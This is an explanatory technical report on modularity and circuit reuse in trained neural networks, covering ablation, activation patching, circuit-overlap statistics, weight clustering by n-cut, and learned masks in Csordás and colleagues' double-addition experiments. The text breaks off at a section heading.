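# Modularity and circuit reuse across tasks in trained neural networks: what has been measured

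## What modularity and reuse mean in a trained network

A neural network computes its output through long chains of additions and multiplications. It learns the numbers it multiplies by, called weights, during training. One set of weights often serves many tasks. For example, a large language model uses the same few billion weights to translate, do arithmetic and answer trivia questions. Researchers studying modularity and reuse investigate how the computation is distributed inside such a network, in particular whether it contains separable parts with identifiable jobs and whether a part that does a job in one task also does it in others.

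Suppose a network receives four numbers, a, b, c and d, and has to output a + b and c + d. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, trained networks on a task like this. Such a network could use one adder for both pairs or a separate adder for each. Both designs can get every answer right, so the outputs may not reveal which one the network learned. Inputs outside the training range sometimes give a hint. If c and d ranged up to 99 in training while a and b never exceeded 49, a shared adder would have been trained on large numbers and should handle a = 80, whereas a separate adder for a and b would have been trained only on numbers up to 49. But a network with a shared adder could also fail at a = 80, because it never learned to route such a large a into the adder. Determining which design the network uses therefore requires examining its internals.

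The same question arises for internal search, in which a network generates candidate plans or answers, evaluates them against a goal and selects one. Some writers expect a system that pursues many goals to use one search procedure for all of them, much as the four-number network might use one adder. Evidence on how much trained networks share machinery in general is relevant to that expectation.

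### Wiring and division of labour

Researchers have no agreed definition of modularity. The survey *Modularity in Deep Learning* (2023) attributes this to the number of properties the word tends to imply (parts that can be replaced, recombined or reused, parts that work alone, parts that specialize). It adopts a minimal definition, that something is modular if it can be broken down into sub-entities. Experiments need a stricter definition, in which a module is a part of a network that performs an identifiable function and can be separated from the rest with little loss to either.

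Structural modularity is a property of the wiring. *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence* (Salatiello, 2026) defines a system as structurally modular if its elements fall into groups with strong connections inside each group and weak connections between groups. One can check for this without knowing what any group does. Functional modularity means that different parts are causally responsible for different functions. Testing for it requires interfering with a part and observing the effect on behaviour.

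In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) tested whether a network's division of labour can be inferred from its wiring, using a network small enough to control completely. It had two groups of 25 neurons, each densely connected internally, with only a fraction p of the possible connections between them. Each group received an image of one handwritten digit, and the correct answer depended on the digits and on whether they were both odd, both even or mixed. Ideally, each group would recognise its own digit and pass the other a single bit. Q, the usual measure of structural modularity, is how much more the connections cluster inside groups than they would in a random graph. For this network, Q = (1 − p)/(2(1 + p)), which reaches its maximum of 0.5 when the groups are unconnected.

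Béna and Goodman consider a network with Q above 0.4 very modular, which here means that fewer than about 11% of the possible connections between the groups exist. At that level the groups still specialized only weakly on three different measures, and specialization rose sharply only as Q approached its maximum. Other networks may do better than this toy one, but it shows that clustered wiring does not guarantee specialization. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) reports a similar result for deep networks, where forcing the weights into clusters reduced accuracy and did not give the clusters meaningful roles.

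### Specialization and reuse

Csordás and colleagues separate functional modularity into two properties. Specialization means using different parts for different functions, and reuse means using the same part wherever the same function is needed. A network can have either without the other. To see this, suppose the network in the opening example must now output both the sum and the product of each pair: a + b, a × b, c + d and c × d.

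| What the network contains | Specialization | Reuse |
|---|---|---|
| One adder and one multiplier, each serving both pairs | yes | yes |
| An adder and a multiplier for the first pair, and another adder and multiplier for the second | yes | no |
| One tangled block that adds and multiplies, serving both pairs | no | yes |
| A tangled block for each pair, both adding and multiplying | no | no |

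All four designs can produce identical answers. In the second row, the network has learned addition twice, and each adder was trained on only half of the examples. This inefficiency is why engineers care about a lack of reuse. Measuring sharing alone can be misleading, because a network with no internal organisation, as in the third row, will also show a lot of sharing.

Real networks fall between the rows of the table, so Csordás and colleagues treat both properties as matters of degree. They also distinguish reuse from composition, which means chaining parts into a larger computation. For example, a network might compose an adder and a multiplier by feeding the adder's output into the multiplier, but use a duplicate adder for another sum instead of reusing the first.

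### The parts of a transformer

Whether two tasks use the same part of a network depends on what counts as a part. The smallest candidate is the single weight, which scales the signal passing from one neuron to another. A neuron adds up its weighted inputs and applies a simple non-linear function to the total; the result is its activation. Csordás and colleagues argue for looking at weights because neurons can act as "wires". Two functions may pass through the same neuron while entirely different weights on either side of it do the computing.

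Language models are usually transformers, and for these most researchers choose larger parts. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, which each layer reads from and adds its results to. Each layer contains several attention heads, which carry information from one token's position to another's, and one MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, a feed-forward network with thousands of neurons that processes each token separately. Because results are added to the stream, a head in an early layer can directly influence an MLP block many layers later.

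A component is one attention head or one whole MLP block. A circuit is a small subset of a network's parts and connections that is causally responsible for one behaviour. Its parts can be components or smaller units such as MLP neurons. The models studied in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) have between 234 and 1,188 components, but between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons.

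Even a single neuron may be too large a unit. Many neurons are polysemantic: they respond to several unrelated properties of the input. One proposed cause is superposition, which *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) defines as a layer of dimension n linearly representing many more than n features. A feature here is a property of the input, such as the text being in French, that the network represents as a direction in the space of activations. A layer of two neurons has room for only two perpendicular directions, but it can represent three features if their directions are 120 degrees apart. When one feature is active at strength 1, a later layer that reads along either of the other directions gets −0.5, the cosine of 120 degrees. If that layer treats negative values as zero, it correctly reads the other features as inactive. If two features are active at once, each reads as 0.5 instead of 1,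 so the scheme works well only when features are rarely active together.

Polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that rotating perpendicular feature directions is enough to produce them. For example, one feature might raise both of two neurons while another raises the first and lowers the second. Both neurons then respond to both features, yet the directions are perpendicular and there are no more features than neurons. For questions of reuse, the cause matters less than the fact that two tasks can depend on the same neuron for unrelated reasons.

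### Ablation and activation patching

Researchers mostly find out what a part does by disabling it or swapping its contents. To disable it, which is called ablation, they set its activation to zero or to its average value, then measure what the network loses. Suppose that ablating one group of weights in the four-number network stops it from computing a + b but not c + d, and that ablating another group does the reverse. Neuroscientists call this pattern a double dissociation and have long used it to reason about brain injuries. Here it would suggest that the network has two adders.

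Béna (2026) notes in *Physical Constraints and Functional Demands Shape Modular Neuromorphic Intelligence* that critics doubt whether disabling one element at a time supports causal conclusions, even when it produces a double dissociation. A part may also look dispensable only because another part does the same work. And removing any part reduces the network's capacity, so any ablation should do some damage. To control for this, Li and Subramani compare each ablation with one that disables a random set of the same size and the same mix of heads and MLP blocks.

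Activation patching replaces the activation of one part of a network with one recorded during a different run. In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter stores the activations from the Eiffel Tower run, then reruns the Colosseum prompt, overwriting the activation at one layer and one token position with the stored one. If the answer moves towards "Paris", that activation carried the information that separates the two prompts. If nothing changes, the information was elsewhere. Li and Subramani describe the opposite direction, copying activations from an altered prompt into the normal run to see which of them spoil the answer. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists causal tracing, interchange intervention and resample ablation among the other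 names for the technique.

Patching and ablation can therefore lead to different conclusions about the same component. Both prompts above call for the name of a city, so a component that only prepares the model to name a city will have much the same activation in each. Patching it will hardly change the output, but zeroing it might ruin both answers.

### Why two tasks might share a part

If ablating one MLP block in a language model makes it fail at both addition and subtraction, the model may well use a common method for them. Perhaps both tasks require the model to work out the size of a number, and the block does that for both. The block would then be a task-general component in the full sense, meaning that it performs the same computation in several tasks.

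But every task may need the block. It might turn raw tokens into a form that later layers can use, in which case ablating it would also harm performance on science questions and grammar. We would then learn nothing about arithmetic from its presence in the circuits for addition and subtraction. Li and Subramani criticize earlier circuit comparisons for taking shared components as evidence of a shared algorithm without checking whether unrelated tasks also needed them.

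A third possibility is that the unit of measurement is too coarse. An MLP block contains thousands of neurons, and some might serve addition while others serve subtraction. The two tasks would then use the same block without sharing any computation.

Each of these rival explanations can be tested. If every task needs the part, ablating it should damage performance on tasks chosen to be unrelated to one another. If the unit is too coarse, the overlap should disappear when one counts neurons instead of blocks. The second test can mislead, because a single computation might be spread over many neurons and use a somewhat different selection of them for each input. Finer counting would then make a genuine overlap disappear too.

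Tasks posed in the same format tend to share the components that process that format, so an overlap that passes both tests can still mislead about which computation the tasks have in common. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) studies two tasks that both end in a yes-or-no answer, and acknowledges that its comparison cannot separate shared weighing of evidence from shared processing of the answer.

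### Measuring overlap, and what chance produces

The usual measure of overlap between two circuits is the Jaccard overlap, also called intersection over union, which is the number of parts they share divided by the number of distinct parts in the two combined. It is 0 for circuits that share nothing and 1 for identical ones. Values in between are lower than intuition suggests. Two circuits of 20 heads that share 10 have 30 distinct heads between them, so their overlap is 10/30, or 0.33, even though each circuit contains half of the other.

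Two circuits drawn at random will also overlap somewhat. Let each hold a fraction q of all the parts in the network. A given part lands in both with probability q², and in at least one with probability 2q − q². The expected overlap is the ratio of the two:

q² / (2q − q²) = q / (2 − q)

For q = 10% the expected overlap is about 5%, and for q = 0.1% it is about 0.05%. Chung, Miasojedow and colleagues (2019) proved the general version, for sets of unequal size, while working on which species live on the same islands (*Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data*). If the sets contain fractions p and q of the items, the expected overlap is pq/(p + q − pq).

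Overlap scores are also hard to interpret when circuits differ in size, because a small circuit can lie entirely inside a large one and still score low. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025), the circuit for subject-verb agreement contains on average 0.71% of a model's connections, and the circuit for a task about coloured objects contains 3.00%. At these sizes the overlap cannot exceed 0.24, even if the larger circuit contains all of the smaller one. Some researchers therefore add a second measure, intersection over minimum, which divides by the size of the smaller circuit and would give 1 in that case.

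The overlap expected by chance depends on how overlap is measured. *Understanding Language Model Circuits through Knowledge Editing* (2024) compares circuits that each contain 5% of a model's parameters and reports the share of one circuit that also appears in another. By chance, that share would be 5%, and most of the observed values are between 13% and 18%. As Jaccard overlaps, the same results are roughly 0.07 to 0.10, and the chance level is 0.026.

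All of this assumes that every part is equally likely to be picked, which is not true of real circuits. Li and Subramani found that, under one common method of circuit discovery, more than 90% of the components in the circuits of two Gemma 2 models were MLP blocks. The smallest model in their study has 234 components, of which 26 are MLP blocks. If two circuits in that model each had 22 MLP blocks and one attention head, picked at random within each type, their expected overlap would be about 0.68, compared with 0.05 under the simple formula. A high overlap between component-level circuits can therefore result solely from a method's tendency to select MLP blocks.

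Significance tests for overlap also assume that every head is equally likely to be picked. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) gives the exact calculation for two sets of ten attention heads. In a model with 1,000 heads, the probability that two such sets share three or more is below one in 10,000, although sharing three gives a Jaccard overlap of only 0.18. A modest overlap can therefore be strong evidence against random selection, but it doesn't show whether the tasks share a computation, because heads that every task needs could produce the same overlap.

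## Clusters in the weights

The overlap measures above identify which parts of a network each task uses. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) instead examines whether image-classification networks divide into parts at all, using only their trained weights.

### Turning a network into a graph

A graph is a set of points joined by lines, called edges. Filan and colleagues treat a network as a graph in which every neuron is a point, including the input pixels and the output units. An edge joins two neurons in adjacent layers, and its weight is the absolute value of the network's weight between them. In convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, the points are channels (the outputs of individual filters), and an edge's weight is the sum of the absolute values in the filter that links two channels.

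The degree of a neuron is the total weight of its edges. The volume of a group of neurons, vol(X), is the sum of their degrees, and W(X, rest) is the total weight of the edges that lead out of the group. For a division of the network into clusters X₁ to X_k, the normalized cut, or n-cut, is

n-cut = W(X₁, rest)/vol(X₁) + … + W(X_k, rest)/vol(X_k)

A low n-cut means that most of the weight stays inside the clusters. Suppose one of the k clusters is picked at random, and then one of the edges attached to its neurons, with heavier edges more likely to be picked. The probability that this edge leads out of the cluster is the n-cut divided by k. Some definitions halve the sum, so values from different papers are not always comparable.

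In a small example network, neurons a1 and a2 each feed neurons b1 and b2. The weights on a1–b1 and a2–b2 are 1, and the weights on a1–b2 and a2–b1 are 0.1, so each neuron has degree 1.1. If we divide the network into {a1, b1} and {a2, b2}, each cluster has volume 2.2 and the edges between the clusters have a total weight of 0.2, so the n-cut is 0.2/2.2 + 0.2/2.2 ≈ 0.18.

### Finding the clusters

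We can try every division of four neurons, but a thousand neurons have too many divisions to try. No known algorithm quickly finds the best division of a large graph. Spectral clustering solves an easier version of the problem and usually gives a good division, though not necessarily the best one.

Suppose each neuron is assigned a number. The matrix L = D⁻¹(D − A), where A holds the edge weights and D the degrees, computes the difference between each neuron's number and the average of its neighbours' numbers, weighted by edge weight. An assignment is an eigenvector of L if each difference is the same multiple of the neuron's own number, and that multiple is the eigenvalue. When the eigenvalue is small, strongly connected neurons have similar numbers.

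The algorithm takes the k eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues. In our example, k is 2. One eigenvector gives every neuron the number 1, so it does not separate them. Its eigenvalue is 0, as in any graph. The other eigenvector gives 1 to a1 and b1 and −1 to a2 and b2. The weighted average of a1's neighbours is then (1 × 1 + 0.1 × −1)/1.1 = 0.82. This differs from a1's own number by 0.18, which is the eigenvalue. Every neuron now has two coordinates, with a1 and b1 at (1, 1) and a2 and b2 at (1, −1). K-means, a standard procedure that sorts points into k groups around k centres, then puts each pair in its own cluster.

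Filan and colleagues set the number of clusters, k, to 12 and define a network's n-cut as the n-cut of the clusters that this algorithm returns. They got similar results on small networks with 4, 7 or 10 clusters, but with 2 clusters none of 40 networks was significantly clusterable.

### Why the control shuffles the weights

Suppose instead that a1–b1 and a1–b2 have weight 1 and both of a2's edges have weight 0.1. The old division then has an n-cut of 1.20. The best division separates a2 from the rest, for an n-cut of 0.2/0.2 + 0.2/4.2 = 1.05. The n-cut has changed even though the four weights are the same as before, because it depends on their arrangement, which we want to measure.

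The n-cut depends on the values of the weights as well as their arrangement, so a low n-cut alone doesn't show that the arrangement is clustered. If training leaves most weights near zero, even a random arrangement may contain groups with few connections between them. Filan and colleagues therefore shuffle the weights within each layer, cluster the shuffled network, and repeat this 50 times. They call a network relatively clusterable if its n-cut is low compared with those of its shuffled versions. A network whose n-cut is lower than all 50 has a p-value of about 0.02.

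The toy network could not pass this test. Its two large weights can occupy the four edges in six ways, of which two give an n-cut of 0.18 and four give 1.05, so a third of all shuffles would match the n-cut of the well-clustered arrangement.

### Results on image classifiers

Filan and colleagues trained three kinds of network. The MLPs had four hidden layers of 256 neurons and learned to classify images from MNIST (handwritten digits) or Fashion-MNIST (clothing). The small convolutional networks (CNNs) had three convolutional layers and learned the same tasks. The larger VGG networks, a standard convolutional design, learned to classify the images in CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes).

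The training runs differed in their use of dropout and pruning. Dropout switches off random neurons at each training step, so that the network cannot depend on any one of them. Pruning removes small weights late in training, here until 90% of the weights are gone. Each row of the table is an average over five networks. The MLPs and small CNNs were trained on MNIST.

| Network | Dropout | Pruned | n-cut | Average n-cut of shuffles | Networks that beat all 50 shuffles |
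|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | no | no | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
| MLP | yes | no | 9.97 | 10.30 | 5 of 5 |
| MLP | no | yes | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| MLP | yes | yes | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| Small CNN | no | no | 10.69 | 10.67 | 0 of 5 |
| Small CNN | yes | no | 10.69 | 10.70 | 0 of 5 |
| Small CNN | no | yes | 10.46 | 10.03 | 0 of 5 |
| Small CNN | yes | yes | 10.27 | 10.07 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG | no | no | 8.19 | 3.82 | 0 of 5 |
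| VGG | yes | no | 8.84 | 8.28 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG | no | yes | 8.13 | 3.60 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG | yes | yes | 6.34 | 7.98 | 5 of 5 |

The MLPs passed every time, but the effect is modest. Before training, their n-cuts lay between 10.2 and 10.4. Divided by the 12 clusters, that means about 86% of the weight attached to an average cluster led out of it. In the most clusterable row for MLPs, which were trained with both dropout and pruning, the share was still 70%.

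The convolutional networks mostly failed the comparison with their shuffles. Some of the VGG networks had far higher n-cuts than their shuffles. If a network has a handful of very large weights, shuffling can leave two neurons joined by one of those weights but only weakly connected to the rest, and cutting off that pair gives a low n-cut. This explanation is a guess for the VGG networks, but Filan and colleagues saw something similar when they penalized the squares of the weights during training (L2 regularization). Some MLPs then reached n-cuts near zero because small groups of neurons had practically lost their connection to the rest. The researchers discarded these networks and retrained. A similar penalty on absolute values (L1) left the MLPs much less clusterable than their shuffles. L2 was also the only setting in which unpruned small CNNs passed reliably.

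Filan and colleagues also tested six networks that others had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. All of them were more clusterable than at least 99% or so of their 100 shuffles, but the margins were small:

| Network | n-cut | Average n-cut of shuffles |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 7.80 | 8.21 |
| VGG-19 | 7.33 | 7.66 |
| ResNet-18 | 7.90 | 8.51 |
| ResNet-34 | 6.32 | 6.38 |
| ResNet-50 | 4.13 | 4.19 |
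| Inception-V3 | 2.91 | 2.94 |

The differences range from about 1% to 7%. For ResNet-50, the n-cuts of the shuffles had a standard deviation of 0.001, so a difference of 0.06 is far larger than chance would explain, though it is very small in practice. Inception-V3 has by far the lowest n-cut, but its shuffles score almost as low, so nearly all of its clustering comes from the parallel branches designed into its architecture.

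These results replaced an earlier, more enthusiastic version, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), which now carries a notice that the 2021 papers supersede it. The 2020 paper looked only at MLPs, divided each into 4 clusters and compared it with 320 shuffles. On greyscale CIFAR-10, without dropout, one of the ten networks was more clusterable than all its shuffles, and five were less clusterable than all of theirs. The paper called the trained networks "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

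### Does clustering follow the structure of the task?

If different clusters do different jobs, tasks that split into independent jobs should produce more clusters. Filan and colleagues tested this by squeezing two MNIST digits side by side into one image. In the "same" version, both halves showed the same digit, and the network had to name it. In the "different" version, the digits were independent, and the network had to output the last digit of their sum. A network can do the second task by processing each half separately and combining the results at the end.

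The pruned networks behaved as predicted on MNIST. The "different" networks had an average n-cut of 8.46, against 9.18 for their shuffles, and all five had a lower n-cut than every one of their shuffles. The "same" networks averaged 8.92 against 9.04, and three of the five had a lower n-cut than every shuffle. On images of clothing, the gap between the networks and their shuffles was only slightly larger for the "different" networks than for the "same" networks (0.41 against 0.35), and the "different" networks had a higher n-cut.

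The four-number network from the previous section shows why this kind of clustering is a poor guide to reuse. Suppose it has one adder neuron for a and b and another for c and d, and every weight is 1. Ignoring the outputs, the two halves share no edges, so the n-cut for two clusters is 0. If a single adder handles both pairs, all four inputs connect to it, and the best division has an n-cut of 1/1 + 1/7 = 1.14, so the network that reuses its adder is less clusterable. A large shared part could still form its own cluster if it had strong internal connections and few outward ones, but sharing doesn't in itself lower the n-cut. A network that splits cleanly on the two-digit task may therefore have learned to recognise digits twice.

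Filan and colleagues also trained MLPs on two mixtures of MNIST digits and images of vertical lines, which the network had to count. If these networks gave each kind of image its own region, their n-cut should be lower than that of networks trained on either kind alone. With pruning and no dropout, the average n-cut was 7.36 for lines and 8.88 for digits, and the two mixtures fell in between, at 7.96 and 8.26. This is evidence against reading the clusters as subtasks, though it is weak because the line dataset is artificial. Few other experiments directly test whether a network keeps two tasks apart in its weights.

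They also trained MLPs on images of random noise with random labels. With 60,000 images the networks learned nothing, and after pruning they were no more clusterable than their shuffles. With 3,000 images and no dropout, they memorized all the labels and became about as clusterable as networks trained on real digits (8.75 against 9.15 for shuffles, significant in ten out of ten cases). So clustering accompanies learning, but here it can't come from a sensible division of the problem, because random labels have no subtasks.

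Networks can perform about equally well with different degrees of clustering. When Filan and colleagues strengthened the initial weights within ten arbitrary groups of neurons and weakened the weights between them, pruned MNIST networks became more clustered, with an n-cut of 5.75 instead of 8.88, at almost the same accuracy (98.3% against 98.4%). Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, went further by placing neurons in a geometric space and penalizing long connections during training. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) extends the approach to reinforcement learning. These methods show that networks can be made modular, but not whether ordinary training makes them so.

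### Clustering by function instead of wiring

The n-cut needs the number of clusters in advance. Q, the measure introduced in the previous section, doesn't. Girvan and Newman devised it for networks in general, and it can be written as a sum over clusters:

Q = Σ (e_c − a_c²)

Here e_c is the share of the graph's total weight that lies inside cluster c, and a_c is the cluster's share of the total volume. If edges were placed at random, a cluster with half the volume would contain a quarter of the weight. In the first toy network, each cluster contains 1/2.2 = 45% of the weight and half the volume, so Q = 2 × (0.45 − 0.25) = 0.41. In the rearranged network, no division scores above 0, the score for keeping all four neurons in one cluster. Béna and Goodman found only weak specialization in the range of Q that includes 0.41.

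*Clustering units in neural networks* (Lange, Rolnick and Kording, 2022) applies Q to a different kind of graph, whose edges measure how similar two hidden neurons are in function. The paper defines function either "upstream", by how neurons respond to inputs (for example, whether their activations rise and fall together across images), or "downstream", by how they affect the output (for example, whether small changes in two neurons move the final layer in the same direction). It uses four measures, each in a normalized and an unnormalized form, which gives eight ways to cluster the same layer.

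One study trained 270 small MLPs on MNIST and kept the 249 that reached at least 80% accuracy. Upstream methods mostly agreed with one another about which neurons belong together, as did downstream methods, but there was little agreement between upstream and downstream methods. Much of the agreement among downstream methods also appeared in untrained networks. Hence even a network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons has no single set of functional modules, since neurons that respond to the same strokes of a digit need not affect the answer in the same way.

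Dropout raised Q more than any other form of regularization Lange and colleagues tried, while the number of clusters barely changed. They had expected it to lower Q by spreading each function over many neurons. They concluded that dropout makes the neurons within a cluster near-copies of each other, presumably so that the network can still function when one is dropped. This may also explain why dropout made Filan and colleagues' MLPs more clusterable. If so, part of that clustering is redundancy, which has little to do with modules in the ordinary sense.

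### Do the clusters do anything?

In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021), several of the same researchers tested whether the clusters have functions. They clustered networks as before, with 16 clusters (32 for ImageNet models), and split each cluster by layer. They then compared each of these groups of neurons with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.

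One test ablates each group and records how much accuracy falls. Hod and colleagues summarize the result in two ways. The Fisher statistic measures whether unusually many groups rank near the top of their random counterparts in accuracy lost; chance gives 0.98, and higher values mean more such groups. The effect measure is 1 when ablating the average group does as much damage as ablating a random one, and higher when it does more. They also computed how unevenly the damage falls across classes, since ablating a part that specializes in recognizing dogs should reduce accuracy on dogs more than on lorries.

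These are the results for clusters based on the weights of the whole network:

| Network | Fisher statistic, damage | Effect measure, damage | Effect measure, unevenness across classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | 2.13 | 1.12 | 0.70 |
| Small CNN, MNIST | 1.29 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50 | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 | 1.21 | 0.79 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 1.42 | 0.93 | 0.96 |

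All five networks have more groups that are important than chance predicts, but in three of them the average group is less important than a random one. Removing an average group does roughly 1.5 times as much damage as removing random neurons in VGG-16, but about half as much in the CIFAR-10 network. So clustering finds some groups that matter and many that don't. Filan acknowledges in his doctoral thesis, *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks* (2024), that not all the groups are important and coherent.

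Every value in the last column is below 1. This may be partly because a group that does little damage cannot do very uneven damage. But in VGG-16, the groups did more damage than random groups and still spread it more evenly across classes. That would be consistent with each group serving many classes, though it doesn't show what the groups compute.

Hod and colleagues also optimized an image for each group of neurons to activate them as strongly as possible. If one image can excite the whole group, its neurons probably respond to related features. The clusters did better than random groups on this test in most networks, though by small margins when the clusters came from weights. The effect measure was 1.04 in VGG-16. In the CIFAR-10 network, it was 0.87 for weight-based clusters and 1.33 for clusters based on correlated activations.

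Redundant neurons would pass this test easily, since near-copies respond to the same image. Hod and colleagues therefore retrained the CIFAR-10 networks without dropout or L2 regularization, which should leave fewer copies. Removing the average weight-based group then did about as much damage as removing a random one (a ratio of 1.03, up from 0.68), but unusually many groups still stood out. They take this as evidence that redundancy does not fully explain their results.

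The clearest link between wiring and function came from a version of the two-digit task, in which clusters divided the work between the two halves of the image. Hod and colleagues trained MLPs to add the two digits, clustered the first layer, and mapped which pixels each cluster responded to. Almost all the clusters favoured one half of the image, and random groups did so much less.

### What a weight graph leaves out

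A graph built from absolute weights contains no information about data. A large weight from a neuron that is never active counts as much as one that carries a signal on every input. The graph also omits the signs of the weights. If a neuron receives input from two others with weights 1 and −1, and those two always have equal activations, their contributions cancel exactly, yet the graph shows two strong connections. The edges also have no direction, so spectral clustering treats a neuron's sources and targets alike.

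The scale of the weights causes a subtler problem. In many networks, a neuron outputs its total input if that is positive and zero otherwise. If we multiply all the weights into such a neuron (and its bias, the constant it adds) by 10 and divide the weights out of it by 10, the network computes the same function. But the graph changes, so a neuron that was evenly between two clusters now clearly belongs with its inputs. Filan and colleagues rescale the weights to a standard form when they train networks to be clusterable, because otherwise training could lower the n-cut without changing the network's function.

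Neurons can also be clustered by their activations, which depend on the input data as well as the weights. Hod and colleagues connected neurons according to the squared correlation of their activations, which still discards the sign. They found no clear overall difference between weight-based and activation-based clustering in how often the clusters were important or coherent.

### Language models

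Filan and colleagues studied only image classifiers. Since then, no one seems to have published work applying the n-cut, with its shuffle control, to the weights of a large language model. The method doesn't carry over directly because the components of a transformer communicate through the residual stream, so no single weight connects a neuron in one MLP block to a neuron in the next.

*Beyond Adjacent Layers* (2026) uses spectral clustering for a different purpose, compressing language models. It groups whole layers in each of thirteen models by the similarity of their representations.

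In *Modularity in Transformers*, Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024) made the closest attempt on neurons, studying Mistral 7B, a language model with about seven billion weights. They sorted the neurons of each MLP block into 128 clusters of equal size by the similarity of their input weights. Separately, they used activations to select the neurons most relevant to each kind of text, then tested this selection by removing them. Removing enough of these neurons to cut next-word accuracy on biomedical papers by about 20% also reduced the model's score on professional medicine questions to 65% of its original value, while its score on professional law questions stayed at 98%. The weight clusters matched the selected neurons better in early and late layers than in the middle.

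That is some evidence that wiring and function correspond in a language model. But when Pochinkov and colleagues repeated the selection in a randomly initialized copy of Mistral, the overlaps between different kinds of text followed a partly similar pattern, so some of the apparent organisation existed before training.

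## Finding subnetworks with learned masks

Clustering groups parts of a network by their connections but doesn't identify what each group does. Csordás and colleagues instead chose a function, such as adding a and b, and searched a trained network for the weights that perform it. After doing this for two functions, they could count the weights that both use and delete one function's weights to see whether the other still works.

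### Learning a mask

Csordás and colleagues first trained a network on its full task and froze the weights. They then picked a subtask, usually a subset of the original training examples, and trained a mask for it. A mask keeps some of the weights and sets the rest to zero.

Networks normally learn by gradient descent, which improves numbers in small steps, but there is no small step between keeping a weight and removing it. Each weight therefore gets an adjustable number l, and stays with probability σ(l) = 1/(1 + e^(−l)). All the l start at about 2.2, for a probability of 0.9. At each training step, the procedure draws two random numbers between 0 and 1 for every weight, U₁ and U₂, and computes a Gumbel-sigmoid sample:

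s = σ(l − log(log U₁ / log U₂))

The weight stays for this step if s is above 0.5. For example, when l is 2.2 and U₁ and U₂ are both 0.5, the logarithm is 0 and s is 0.9, so the weight stays. With the same l, if U₁ is 0.01 and U₂ is 0.9, the logarithm is about 3.8 and s is 0.17, so the weight is dropped. Overall, the weight stays with the intended probability, σ(l). This follows because s exceeds 0.5 exactly when U₁ is greater than U₂ raised to the power e^l. For a given U₂, that has probability 1 − U₂^(e^l), and the average over all values of U₂ is 1 − 1/(e^l + 1), which equals σ(l).

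The cut-off at 0.5 has no slope for gradient descent to follow, so training uses the straight-through estimator. The network computes its output with the 0 or 1, but gradient descent adjusts l as if the network had used s, which changes smoothly.

Training minimizes the error on the subtask plus a penalty of α times the sum of all the l. The penalty pushes every l down, while the error pushes up the l of weights the subtask needs. After training, Csordás and colleagues keep the weights whose probability is above 0.5. They use a binary mask because rescaling weights could make the network compute something new.

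If the penalty weight α is too small, weights that neither function needs stay in both masks and look shared, and if it is too large, the mask loses weights that the function does need. Csordás and colleagues chose α by training a mask on the full task, raising α until accuracy started to drop and then lowering it slightly. They also checked that the result is repeatable. In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, two masks trained for the same pair of classes had an average Jaccard overlap of 93%.

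The network is then run on both subtasks with each mask applied, and again with the mask inverted, which deletes exactly the weights that the original mask keeps. If the kept weights perform only one subtask, the masked network should succeed only on that subtask, and the network with the inverted mask only on the other.

### Two adders for double addition

The researchers tested reuse with the four-number task from the start of the report, which asks for a + b and c + d. All sums are modulo 100, so only the last two digits count, and guessing gets 1% right. Each pair has its own input and output units. The researchers trained a feed-forward network and an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries a memory from one time step to the next. The feed-forward network received one pair at a time, with the other set to zero, because it could not use one adder for both pairs at the same time. The table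 gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over ten runs.

| Network | Tested on | Only pair 1's weights | Pair 1's weights deleted | Only pair 2's weights | Pair 2's weights deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | a + b | 100 | 20 | 1 | 92 |
| Feed-forward | c + d | 1 | 94 | 100 | 21 |
| LSTM | a + b | 100 | 2 | 1 | 99 |
| LSTM | c + d | 1 | 100 | 100 | 2 |

The 1% in the third column is expected, because training a mask on a + b does not favor keeping the weights that read c and d. The fourth column shows that without the weights that compute a + b, the networks still get c + d right 94% or 100% of the time. A network that used a single adder for both sums would have failed at both. The LSTM could have used the same weights to add the pairs one after the other, but it did not, even when the researchers forced it to process them in turn (96% on c + d).

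Deleting input and output weights is bound to lower accuracy on a pair, so Csordás and colleagues repeated the test on the hidden layers alone, keeping every input and output weight that the full task needs. Deleting pair 1's hidden weights left the LSTM 97% accurate on c + d and 16% accurate on a + b. The feed-forward network was 62% accurate on c + d and 7% on a + b, so its adders are less cleanly separated than they appear in the table.

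In another variant, Csordás and colleagues left the input and output layers completely unmasked. The networks then scored around 90% on both pairs, including the one whose hidden weights had been removed. The networks apparently contain several subnetworks that can each do the task, which Csordás and colleagues do not explain. If the hidden layers held several interchangeable adders, the two masks might have selected different ones by accident.

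One of their controls is evidence against this. They copied the input and output weights of one pair over those of the other, which made the pairs indistinguishable to the hidden layers, and trained the masks again. The two masks now shared almost all of their hidden weights. Mask training can therefore detect a shared adder when there is one, and it doesn't pick at random among spare copies. The original networks can fairly be described as having learned two adders, though each may have backups.

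### Sharing follows the inputs and outputs

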